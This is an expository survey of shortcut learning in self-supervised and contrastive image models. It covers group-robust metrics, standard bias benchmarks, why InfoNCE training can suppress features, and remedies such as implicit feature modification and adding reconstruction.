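# Shortcut learning and spurious correlations in contrastive and self-supervised models, and methods for removing them

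## Shortcuts, spurious correlations and how self-supervised models are trained

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model solves its training task using a feature that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. For example, an image classifier may recognise boats by the water around them and then misjudge a boat on a trailer. Most research on the problem concerns supervised learning, where people label every training example with the right answer. Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled data, using a task whose answers come from the data itself, such as matching two altered copies of one photograph or filling in a missing part. These networks can also come to rely on easy features like background or colour, but the usual fixes depend on labels and so do not carry over directly.

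The *target attribute* is the property a classifier should predict, such as the species of a bird. A *bias attribute* is another property, such as the background, that is correlated with the target in the training data but may not be elsewhere. This relationship is called a *spurious correlation*. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a *shortcut*, which occurs only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

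The survey traces spurious correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend time near water. Others come from how the data was collected, as when a photographer's signature appears on every waterbird picture and no landbird picture. More careful collection can remove the signature but not the link between waterbirds and water. Whether a correlation counts as spurious also depends on the task. Someone mapping habitats would want the model to use the background and ignore the bird. This is a problem for self-supervised learning, because the people who train a network often do not know what others will later use it for.

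Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, give the definitions that much of the later work uses. They call a dataset biased if the bias attribute $a_b$ nearly determines the target $y$ and some unintended decision rule can read $a_b$ from the input. They write the first condition as $H(y\mid a_b)\approx 0$, where $H$ measures the uncertainty about $y$ that remains once one knows $a_b$. Examples that the unintended rule classifies correctly are *bias-aligned*, and those it gets wrong are *bias-conflicting*.

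### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

A dataset of 1,000 images might contain 475 boats on water, 475 cars on roads, 25 boats on roads (on trailers) and 25 cars on water (aboard ferries). The rule "water means boat, road means car" ignores the vehicle. It is right on the 950 bias-aligned images and wrong on the 50 bias-conflicting ones, so its accuracy is 95% on average but 0% on the conflicting images. A rule based on the vehicle that is 90% accurate on both backgrounds has a lower average, so choosing a model by average accuracy would wrongly favor the background rule.

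The remedy is to score each group separately. A *group* consists of all examples with one combination of target and bias attribute, so the boats and cars form four groups. If $D_g$ is the set of test examples in group $g$, $G$ the set of groups and $f$ the classifier, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_g=\frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y],$$

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g\in G}\mathrm{Acc}_g,\qquad \text{unbiased accuracy}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\mathrm{Acc}_g .$$

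The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0% and an unbiased accuracy of 50%, while the vehicle rule scores 90% on both. The unbiased accuracy of a rule that uses only the shortcut depends on the number of classes. With ten digits and ten colours, only ten of the 100 groups are bias-aligned, so a rule that uses only colour gets 10%, no better than guessing.

Real networks rarely follow the shortcut so purely, and their training accuracy may not reveal that they use it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained image classifiers in the standard way, by minimising average loss over the training set (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). The networks reached at least 99.9% accuracy on even the worst training group. On new images of birds, average accuracy was 97.3% but worst-group accuracy was 60.0%; on hair colour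 in portraits, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. These are old results from an older kind of network, but they show why a low training error doesn't rule out reliance on a shortcut. As Steinmann and colleagues point out, a large network can memorise the exceptions instead of learning the feature that would handle them.

All of this requires *group labels*, which record the bias attribute of each example. A method may train without them but still need them on a validation set to choose its settings. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and examined what happens when group labels are unavailable. Earlier work had reported losses of over 20% in worst-group accuracy when researchers chose models by average accuracy. Choosing by the accuracy of the worst class, which requires only ordinary labels, reduced worst-group accuracy by less than 2% on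 average. The study also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of their predictions for some class were wrong. This is a reason not to rely on worst-group accuracy alone.

### Five benchmarks

*Colored MNIST* adds colour to MNIST, a collection of grey handwritten digits. Nam and colleagues drew ten colours at random, paired each digit with one of them, and painted most images of that digit in a slightly varied shade of its own colour. The remaining images received one of the other nine colours. Depending on the setting, 95%, 98%, 99% or 99.5% of the 60,000 training images are bias-aligned. The hardest setting has about 300 conflicting images across 90 combinations of digit and colour, or about three per combination. Some papers, including *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study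 of self-supervised networks, use a version with only two classes of digit, so scores on "Colored MNIST" may not be comparable between papers.

*Corrupted CIFAR-10* is built the same way from 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, with image damage in place of colour. One version uses effects such as snow, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression, and another uses mostly noise and blur. At 99.5% alignment, about 250 images conflict with the correlation. The damage also destroys information about the object, which colouring a digit hardly does. When Nam and colleagues trained networks on data without the spurious correlation, the networks recognised about 80% of the damaged objects and 96% of the coloured digits, so any method's score should be judged against those ceilings.

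Sagawa and colleagues made *Waterbirds* by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The water backgrounds show ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of both waterbirds and landbirds appear on the matching background. *CelebA* consists of real portraits of celebrities, with blond or non-blond hair as the target and annotated gender as the bias attribute. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the group sizes for both datasets.

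| Dataset | Group | Type | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | aligned | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | aligned | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | conflicting | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | conflicting | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | aligned | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
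| CelebA | Blond woman | aligned | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | conflicting | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Blond man | conflicting | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

Backgrounds are balanced within each type of bird in the Waterbirds test set, but not in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight their average accuracy by the training proportions, so an unweighted average from another paper will look lower for the same model.

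The division into aligned and conflicting groups fits CelebA less well than the dataset's popularity suggests. The division used here follows *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (2023), which counts blond women and non-blond men as the majority. But the largest single group is non-blond women, and the rule "woman means blond, man means not blond" would be right on only 55% of the training images. The useful shortcut applies only to men. Because 98% of them are not blond, a classifier loses little accuracy by never calling a man blond. The classes are also imbalanced, so a classifier that always answers "not blond" gets 85% of the training set right. Yang and colleagues compare the datasets using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, and report 0.87 for Waterbirds and 0.31 for CelebA.

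*MetaShift*, at 0.41, lies between them. It is strictly a method for building datasets from a large collection of annotated photographs. In the commonly used version, the task is to classify images as cats or dogs, with cats more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors. This version is small, with 2,276 training, 349 validation and 874 test images according to *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025).

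Accuracy scores are noisy when the group is small. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so a true accuracy of 85% on that group has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points from sampling alone, and a two-point lead in worst-group accuracy means little there. Researchers have begun to address other weaknesses in the datasets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still tests on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, but adds a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels and versions in which the make-up of the minority groups, such as the mix of bird species, changes between training and test. Under such a change, the worst-group accuracy of one competing method, progressive data expansion, fell by about 34.7%, so a good score on the original test set may depend partly on the particular birds in it.

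### Training without labels

Most self-supervised methods for images follow the same steps:

1. The training program draws an unlabelled image, say a boat on a lake.
2. It makes two *views* of the image by altering it at random, twice: cropping, flipping, changing the colours. One view might show the bow and some sky, the other the hull in grey.
3. An *encoder*, the network under training, turns each view into a vector, the *representation*.
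4. A loss function scores the two vectors, chiefly on how closely they agree, and the program adjusts the encoder to lower the loss. Many methods compute the loss on the output of a small extra network, which they discard afterwards.
5. After many passes over the data, the researcher freezes the encoder and trains a *linear probe* on top of it, a linear classifier that predicts the target attribute from the representation.

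Only the last step, training the probe, uses labels. The probe can only weight and add the numbers in the representation, so its accuracy indicates which properties of the image the encoder has made easy to use. Hamidieh and colleagues train the probe on groups of equal size so that this training does not encourage it to rely on the background.

An encoder can make views agree perfectly by outputting the same vector for every image. The families of methods differ mainly in how they prevent this trivial solution. *Contrastive* methods push apart the views of different images, called negatives, usually with the InfoNCE loss, which trains the encoder to pick the matching view out of a set. SimCLR takes its negatives from the other images in the same batch. MoCo uses a slowly changing copy of the encoder to produce representations, and takes its negatives from a queue of those saved from earlier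 batches.

Another family of methods needs no negatives. In BYOL, a network uses one view of an image to predict the representation that a slowly updated copy of itself produces from the other view. SimSiam drops the slow copy and blocks the training signal from flowing through one of the two branches. DINO trains a student network to match the output of a slowly updated teacher, and centres and sharpens the teacher's outputs to prevent collapse. Barlow Twins trains each feature to agree across views and different features to be uncorrelated. VICReg is similar but adds a term that keeps every feature varying from image to image. Masked autoencoders (MAE) hide most of an image and train an encoder and decoder to reconstruct the missing pixels, without comparing views.

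In *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, Chuang and colleagues (2020) use "debiased" to mean corrected for a bias in the choice of negatives, rather than for spurious correlations with features such as background or hair colour. A contrastive method draws its negatives from the whole dataset, so some belong to the same class as the original image; with ten equally common classes, one in ten does. The encoder then learns to separate two images of boats, for example. Chuang and colleagues write the data distribution as a mixture, $p(x')=\tau^+p_x^+(x')+\tau^-p_x^-(x')$, where $\tau^+$ is the probability that a random image $x'$ shares the class of $x$, and use extra matching views to correct the loss for these *false negatives*. Even with no false negatives, an encoder could still learn a shortcut, such as telling boats from cars by the water. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020)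 uses "debiasing" in the same sense as Chuang and colleagues, and *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) builds on their correction.

### Shortcuts in early training tasks

There is a decent argument that training without labels should avoid shortcuts. A supervised classifier can use water to predict the label "boat", and once it gets 950 of 1,000 images right, little error remains to make it learn features of the hull. Training without labels doesn't reward predicting "boat" from water. An encoder that must distinguish one photograph from thousands of others, many of which also contain water, would seem to need features of the hull as well.

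The argument has two gaps. Boats still appear on water in the unlabelled photographs, so removing the labels does not remove the correlation. The artificial task also has right answers, and some easy feature may predict them.

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) ran into the latter problem early, in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*. Their network saw two patches from one photograph and had to predict which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first. They hoped this would require recognising objects and their parts. Expecting that lines and textures running from one patch into the next would reveal the answer, they left a gap of about half a patch and shifted each patch by up to seven pixels. They had not expected the network to use chromatic aberration, which occurs because a lens focuses different colours slightly differently. In some cameras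 it shrinks the green channel towards the centre of the image, which leaves faint colour fringes that depend on position. A network can locate each patch from these fringes and work out the relative position without recognising any objects.

Doersch and colleagues noticed that the network sometimes treated patches from the same place in their photographs as similar, whatever they showed. To check whether a patch's position could be inferred from the patch alone, they trained a network to predict its absolute coordinates. On the 10% of images where the network did best, its error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the green-magenta component of the colours raised the error to 0.321, which weakened the cue but did not eliminate it. Randomly dropping two of the three colour channels produced a final representation that was about as good.

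Five years later, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, measured how much damage such a cue can do. Their main example was a task in which a network must identify whether a photograph has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Logos and watermarks reveal the answer because text has an obvious right way up. In a controlled test, they added either a small arrow in a corner or an artificial colour fringe to CIFAR-10 images. The network used these cues to solve the rotation task and learned almost nothing about objects. A linear probe for object category reached 81.8% accuracy on a network trained with clean images, but only 17.8% with the arrow and 19.3% with the fringe, where guessing gives 10%.

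Their remedy was a second network, the "lens", which makes small changes to each image to make the task harder, under a penalty for changing too much. If $L(x)$ is the altered image, the lens minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}+\lambda\sum_i\lVert x_i-L(x_i)\rVert^2$, where the first term falls as the encoder does worse and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With the planted cues, the lens brought the probe's accuracy back to 76.8% and 73.5%. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled images, it raised accuracy by between 1.8 and 3.7 points across four training tasks. Either natural shortcuts reduce accuracy far less than planted ones or the lens finds only some of them, and the experiments do not show which.

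Minderer and colleagues also recognized that shortcuts can be useful features, so they gave the probe the representations of both the original image and the one altered by the lens. Someone might later want to detect watermarks, for example, and a dog's eyes, which the lens also altered, are a useful feature as well as an easy cue to rotation.

One of their four tasks resembled contrastive learning, in that it drew copies of the same image together and pushed other images away. In this task the lens shifted colours across the whole picture, which suggests that the dominant colour was enough to match the copies. Applying the lens to SimCLR did not improve ImageNet accuracy but helped on a range of other tasks. The lens also learned to make some of the same alterations that SimCLR's designers had built into their views by hand.

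## The contrastive loss and the features it can leave out

If the dominant colour is enough to match two views of a photograph, contrastive training may do little to make the encoder record shapes too. How strongly training encourages the encoder to record shapes depends partly on the loss function. This is usually InfoNCE, which Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026) still call the standard contrastive objective in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*.

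### InfoNCE and its temperature

The encoder $f$ turns each view into a vector of length 1. For a view $x$, called the anchor, the loss compares one matching view $x^+$ with $m$ negatives $x_1^-,\dots,x_m^-$. Write $s_+=f(x)^\top f(x^+)$ for the anchor's similarity to its match and $s_i=f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)$ for its similarity to negative $i$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_m(f)=-\,\mathbb{E}\log q_+,\qquad q_+=\frac{\exp(s_+/\tau)}{\exp(s_+/\tau)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp(s_i/\tau)}.$$

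Each similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ranges from −1 to 1. The fraction $q_+$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct one of the $m+1$ candidates, and its negative logarithm is large when $q_+$ is small. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random draws of images and views.

The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number, chosen by the researcher, that sets how much a difference in similarity counts. If the match has a similarity of 0.9 and five negatives each have 0.5, the match gets a probability of 0.31 at $\tau=0.5$ and 0.92 at $\tau=0.1$. Training pushes each negative away in proportion to its term in the sum, so temperature also affects how much each negative matters. A negative with similarity 0.8 gets about 3 times the push of one with similarity 0.2 at $\tau=0.5$, and about 400 times at $\tau=0.1$. A low temperature therefore concentrates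 training on the images that the encoder can barely tell apart from the anchor.

### When one easy feature is enough

Suppose colour takes ten equally common values and the encoder records nothing else. The model can be sure of the match only if no negative has the same colour. The probability of this is $0.9^m$, which is about 0.59 with 5 negatives and about $2\times10^{-12}$ with 255. Otherwise it can only guess among the candidates with that colour, so its overall chance of picking the match is $(1-0.9^{m+1})/(0.1(m+1))$. The table gives that chance, and the chance if the encoder also records a shape with ten values.

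| What the encoder records | 5 negatives | 255 negatives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 17% | 0.4% |
| Colour | 78% | 3.9% |
| Colour and shape | 98% | 36% |

An encoder that represents only colour identifies the positive most of the time when there are 5 negatives. With 255 negatives, representing shape as well makes it correct nine times as often. SimCLR takes its negatives from the batch, so larger batches should make the encoder less likely to leave out shape.

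Negatives can force the model to learn more than an easy feature only when that feature has few values. A feature that carries $k$ bits takes $2^k$ values, so it takes roughly $2^k$ negatives before one of them is likely to share the anchor's value. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) points out that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images, which is larger than most datasets. The exact mix of colours in a photograph could easily carry that much information.

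### Encoders that reach the minimum without a feature

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, worked out what happens with an unlimited number of negatives. They model an image as $x=g(z^1,\dots,z^n)$, where each $z^j$ is a feature such as colour or shape, drawn independently of the others, and $g$ never produces the same image from different features. For a set of features $S$ with values $z^S$, they define two extremes:

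- $f$ *suppresses* $S$ if the distribution of $f(x)$ is the same for every value of $z^S$.
- $f$ *distinguishes* $S$ if different values of $z^S$ always send images to regions that do not overlap.

An encoder that suppresses colour scatters red and blue images over the sphere of possible representations in the same pattern, so no classifier can recover the colour from the representation. An encoder that distinguishes colour puts red and blue images in separate regions. Most trained encoders fall in between.

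Because the features are independent, this kind of suppression can happen without a spurious correlation. An encoder can drop shape because it can solve the matching task using colour alone.

As $m$ grows, the loss approaches, up to constants,

$$\mathcal{L}(f)=\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}.$$

The first term, alignment, is lowest when matching views have identical representations. The second, uniformity, is lowest when representations spread evenly over the sphere. By Proposition 1, if every feature is uniformly distributed on a sphere of the same dimension, then for any feature, some encoder that suppresses it and some encoder that distinguishes it both minimize this loss.

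An encoder that outputs only the value of the colour feature minimises the contrastive loss. Two views of an image have the same colour, so their representations align perfectly. Colour values are spread evenly over the sphere, so the representations are too. By the same argument, an encoder that outputs only shape also minimises the loss.

The assumption of uniform features limits the result to easy features rich enough to tell any two images apart. A colour with ten values, for example, cannot cover a sphere, so with unlimited negatives an encoder that records only that colour would not reach the minimum. The proof also constructs only encoders that keep a single feature, so it does not show that keeping all of them is optimal, or which minimum training will find. It does show that suppression is not merely a sign of too little training.

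Proposition 2 covers hard pairs, where the anchor, its match and all the negatives always share the features in $S$. For example, every image in a comparison might be red, or every one blue. Any encoder that minimises the limiting loss then suppresses $S$. Red images have to spread over the whole sphere to be told apart, and so do blue ones. Both colours therefore have the same distribution. Hard negatives can thus force an encoder to learn new features while suppressing the ones they share with the anchor.

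### Experiments with competing features

Robinson and colleagues looked for these effects in two artificial datasets. *Trifeature*, which Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen had made, independently varies colour, shape and texture, with ten values for each. Each of the 1,000 combinations appears in 100 images. *STL-digits* places nine copies of a handwritten digit on a photograph from STL-10, a dataset with ten kinds of object. The team trained 33 SimCLR encoders on Trifeature and 7 on STL-digits, varying the temperature and the hardness of the negatives. For Trifeature, they left out SimCLR's usual random colour changes so that colour stayed intact in both views.

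They then compared each encoder's InfoNCE loss with the errors of a linear probe. Encoders with a lower loss made fewer errors on colour and digits but more on shape, texture and the STL-10 objects. The encoder with the lowest loss would have been a poor choice for those three tasks. The correlation is across encoders trained with different settings, so it doesn't show that shape errors increase as the loss falls within a single training run. The sample is also small, at seven encoders, and the team computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5, which probably favours encoders trained at that temperature.

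The settings had a clearer effect. At high temperatures or with easy negatives, the Trifeature encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Low temperatures or hard negatives improved shape and texture and made colour worse, as Proposition 2 would suggest. A probe can read colour fairly accurately even from an untrained network, which is one reason to call colour the easy feature. On STL-digits, harder comparisons improved object recognition and worsened digit recognition. When the comparisons were too easy, the probe recognised objects less well after training than before.

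In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) later trained SimCLR on Trifeature at temperatures of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 and found shape accuracies of 66%, 81% and 44%, while colour accuracy stayed at 100%. Shape accuracy was highest at 0.25 rather than at the lowest temperature, and colour accuracy did not fall when shape accuracy improved. The trade-off may therefore depend on other details of training, and Robinson and colleagues note that their colour results varied a good deal from run to run.

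In one experiment, Chen and colleagues controlled the competition between features directly by overlaying handwritten digits on ImageNet photographs and varying the number of different digit images. The more digit images they used, the better a digit could identify its photograph. As the number rose, a supervised network's accuracy on ImageNet classes hardly changed. With SimCLR, a probe's accuracy on the digits rose while its accuracy on ImageNet classes fell dramatically. Changing the batch size made a negligible difference.

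Another experiment used images of two digits on a 112 × 112 pixel canvas. One digit was always 20 pixels across, and the other was between 20 and 80. The table shows a linear probe's accuracy on the fixed-size digit.

| Training | Other digit 20 px | 40 px | 50 px | 60 px | 80 px |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised | 99.1% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | 97.8% | 96.2% | 96.5% | 88.5% | 39.9% |
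| SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | 98.7% | 98.3% | 87.5% | 24.9% | 20.3% |
| Untrained network | 16.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, accuracy on the small digit fell almost to the level of an untrained network when the competing digit was largest. A lower temperature delayed this drop but didn't prevent it. Crowding alone doesn't explain the drop, because when Chen and colleagues trained with eight digits of equal size placed at random on the canvas, accuracy on a single digit was 98.9%, the same as after training with one.

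The most extreme test gave each image extra channels that encoded a random number in binary. Every pixel of a channel had the same value, and both views of an image kept the same number while random cropping and recolouring changed the picture itself. A few bits sharply reduced a probe's accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the picture completely. Changing the contrastive loss or the batch size did not prevent this, and neither did MoCo's queue of saved negatives. A lower temperature helped slightly but gave worse representations when there were no extra bits.

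Negatives are probably not the whole cause either, because BYOL, which uses none, had the same problem in preliminary tests. A variational autoencoder, which learns by compressing an image and reconstructing it, lost much less. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their images are unrealistic; real photographs, for example, don't have extra channels containing a serial number. But a contrastive encoder can use anything that both views share and other images lack, which is why these methods rely so heavily on random alterations to remove easy features.

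### Why training settles on the easy feature

Proposition 1 shows that good solutions may lack a feature, but not why training would prefer them. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, attribute this to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple solutions. They prove their results for a linear encoder, $f(x)=Wx+b$ with $p$ outputs, and replace InfoNCE with a loss that is easier to analyse, the spectral contrastive loss:

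$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big].$$

Their inputs are sums of separate features plus noise. In their example, the class feature says whether an animal is a dog or a cat, the subclass feature says whether it is fluffy, and each image also has one of $K-2$ background features. If $\phi_k$ is the strength of feature $k$, the variance is $\phi_1^2$ for class, $\phi_2^2$ for subclass and $\phi_k^2/(K-2)$ for each background, since each background appears in only some of the images. The theorem lists these variances with the number 1, which accounts for the constant part of the output. If $p\le K$ and $\phi_1^2$ is not among the $p$ largest entries, the lowest-loss encoder with the smallest weights drops the class feature entirely, even though another encoder with the same loss keeps it.

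For instance, suppose the class (dog or cat) has variance 0.3, the subclass (fluffiness) has variance 0.6, and two backgrounds have variances 0.8 and 0.2. An encoder with three outputs can keep the entries 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The solution with the smallest weights encodes one background and the fluffiness, but not whether the animal is a dog or a cat.

More outputs would solve this problem. On CIFAR-10 images with two shared random bits, Xue and colleagues raised accuracy on the finer categories from 34.4% to 76.7% by increasing a width setting from 4 to 128. That setting enlarges the network as well as the representation, so the extra capacity may account for part of the gain. They also prove that the solution with the smallest weights drops the class feature, however many outputs the encoder has, if every image has its own background and the random alterations disturb the class feature slightly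 but leave the background untouched.

The same bias can affect contrastive learning with labels, where any two images of the same class count as a match. Training then tends to merge the subclasses within each class, a failure called *class collapse*. Xue and colleagues prove that some minima of the loss do not collapse the subclasses on new data, but the minimum with the smallest weights does. They also found that networks can learn subclasses and then lose them. When they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100 with labels for 20 broad categories, a probe's accuracy on the 100 finer categories rose for about 200 passes over the data and then fell, while accuracy on the broad categories never dropped.

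Training with labels and training without them lose different features, so combining the two losses can help with both failures. The labels keep the class feature in the representation, and the unlabelled comparisons keep features that the labels ignore. On MNIST with random bits, a weighted sum of the losses raised accuracy from 61.2% with unlabelled training alone to 79.4%. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy on the finer categories from 26.1% with labelled training alone to 41.4%. The combined loss requires labels for the target attribute, which people training a general-purpose encoder usually lack.

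The theory's weak point is that Xue and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights. In their simulations, gradient descent behaves as the theorems predict, but they present its role in class collapse as a conjecture.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, offer another explanation, that training gets stuck. An encoder with few outputs has to lose information. Adding outputs that are always zero leaves every similarity unchanged, so the loss stays the same and a gradient that was zero remains zero. Training in the larger space can therefore also stop at the encoder that lost information. They calculate that the best attainable loss hardly improves beyond about 200 dimensions, so the loss at such a point can be close to the true minimum.

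Their proof shows that these points are either local minima or saddle points, and training can move away from a saddle point. It also doesn't show that training reaches any of these points in the first place. The experiments do support the claim that a larger representation is not always enough. On images that combine a digit with a background object, SimCLR's digit accuracy was 16.0% with 512 dimensions and 15.8% with 1,024. This result is also consistent with Xue and colleagues' theorem about images that each have their own background, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

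### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues wanted to make the comparisons harder without losing the features the encoder had already learned. Their method, *implicit feature modification* (IFM), changes the representations instead of the images. The anchor's representation is $v$, its match's is $v^+$, and the negatives' are $v_i^-$. IFM moves $v^+$ and each $v_i^-$ by at most $\varepsilon$, in whatever direction raises the loss most.

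Finding such a worst case usually takes several rounds of computation. Here the gradients give it directly:

$$\nabla_{v_i^-}\ell=q_i\,\frac{v}{\tau},\qquad \nabla_{v^+}\ell=(q_+-1)\,\frac{v}{\tau},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for one anchor, and $q_i$ and $q_+$ are the probabilities that the model assigns to negative $i$ and to the match. The probabilities change as the vectors move, but the direction is always that of the anchor $v$. This makes sense because the loss depends on the other vectors only through their similarity to $v$. The worst case is therefore to move every negative towards the anchor, to $v_i^-+\varepsilon v$, and the match away from it, to $v^+-\varepsilon v$. Since $v$ has length 1, each move changes a similarity by exactly $\varepsilon$. In terms of the original similarities $s_+$ and $s_i$, the loss becomes

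$$\ell_\varepsilon=-\log\frac{\exp((s_+-\varepsilon)/\tau)}{\exp((s_+-\varepsilon)/\tau)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp((s_i+\varepsilon)/\tau)}.$$

One step of training then runs as follows:

1. Encode the batch and compute the similarities.
2. Compute the ordinary InfoNCE loss $\ell$.
3. Subtract $\varepsilon$ from the similarity of the match, add $\varepsilon$ to the similarities of the negatives, and compute the loss again to get $\ell_\varepsilon$.
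4. Update the encoder to lower the average of $\ell$ and $\ell_\varepsilon$.

The change takes two lines of code and adds almost no computation. The ordinary loss is meant to preserve the features the model already uses, and the modified loss is meant to encourage new features.

The change to the loss is modest. Dividing the fraction by $e^{-\varepsilon/\tau}$ turns $\ell_\varepsilon$ into ordinary InfoNCE with every negative counted $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 1.5 times at $\tau=0.5$ and 7.4 times at $\tau=0.1$. With unlimited negatives, the extra weight only adds the constant $2\varepsilon/\tau$ to the loss, which does not move its minima. Proposition 1 therefore also applies to the modified loss, and any benefit has to come from training with a limited number of negatives. The step also cannot target a particular feature, such as colour, for removal.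 Robinson and colleagues say that their method does not readily reveal which features it removes and is poorly suited to pixel-level shortcuts.

On Trifeature, IFM improved the probe's accuracy, averaged over three runs, on colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. On STL-digits, it improved object recognition only slightly but did not harm digit recognition. Gains on ordinary photographs were small. With MoCo-v2, an improved version of MoCo, the best setting raised accuracy from 91.8% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10, from 69.0% to 70.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.4% to 81.1% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

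The team also ran tests on lung scans from 9,180 people. The largest gain was in predicting how much air a person can breathe out in one second, where $R^2$, the share of variance explained, rose from 0.566 to 0.615. The 8.7% improvement they report is this relative increase. Accuracy on a breathlessness score rose from 50.4% to at most 50.6%, which is within the variation between runs.

Zhang and colleagues later compared IFM with plain SimCLR on three datasets. IFM raised shape accuracy on Trifeature from 81% to 99%. On images that combine a CIFAR-10 photograph with a handwritten digit in a separate channel, it lowered accuracy on the photograph from 29% to 11%, close to chance. Across eight tasks, IFM averaged 82% and SimCLR 83%. IFM can therefore improve a feature that the encoder has partly learned, but there is little evidence that it can recover one that is almost completely suppressed.

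In their own method, they accept the trade-off in Proposition 2 and train several encoders. After training the first, they cluster the images by their representations. They train the next encoder using only negatives from the anchor's cluster, which share the features the first encoder learned, so the new encoder has to learn others. The final representation concatenates the outputs of all the encoders. With three encoders, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs reached 87% while accuracy on the digits stayed at 99%, and the average over the eight tasks was 93%. This requires three rounds of training and makes the representation three times as long. With only two clusters per round, however, the photographs remained suppressed until the fifth encoder, which abruptly learned them and did worse on the digits.

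### Adding reconstruction

An encoder that must help to rebuild the image cannot discard a visible object without paying for it in reconstruction error. Li and colleagues use this in *predictive contrastive learning*. As with masked autoencoders, they hide patches of each image and train the encoder and a decoder to restore it. The same encoder also learns from pairs of views. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_c+\lambda\mathcal{L}_p,\qquad \mathcal{L}_p=\lVert D(E(M(x)))-x\rVert^2,$$

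where $\mathcal{L}_c$ is InfoNCE, $M$ hides the patches, $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder, and $\lambda$ is 10 in all their experiments. Training begins with reconstruction alone and adds the contrastive loss later. The decoder is needed only during training.

Robinson and colleagues had already objected to a 2020 preprint of this work, writing that combining contrastive learning with an autoencoder harms the representation of some features in order to avoid suppressing others. The published results support this objection, but the harm is small. On images that combine digits and background objects, the best contrastive scores were 15.8% for digits and 49.0% for backgrounds, while predictive contrastive learning scored 88.3% and 46.5%. On a collection of faces, the best contrastive scores were 44.5% for age, 78.6% for gender and 62.3% for ethnicity, while predictive contrastive learning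 scored 50.0%, 87.2% and 61.2%. Losing 1 to 3 points on the dominant feature to gain 6 to 73 points on the others seems worthwhile for most purposes, though not if the dominant feature is the target attribute.

On ImageNet, the benefit of adding reconstruction to contrastive learning depends on how well the augmentations already remove easy features. With the full set of augmentations, MoCo scored 71.1% and predictive contrastive learning, which combines the two tasks, scored 71.0%. With random cropping only, MoCo fell to 59.0% and predictive contrastive learning to 64.1%. Reconstruction alone never got above 43.7%, so it cannot replace contrastive learning.

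All of these figures come from frozen encoders. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on labelled digits, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 14.9% to 92.4%, compared with 93.3% for their own method. Suppression did much less damage once the encoder could learn from labels, but it remains a problem for anyone who uses a frozen encoder or has few labels, and for searches that compare representations directly.

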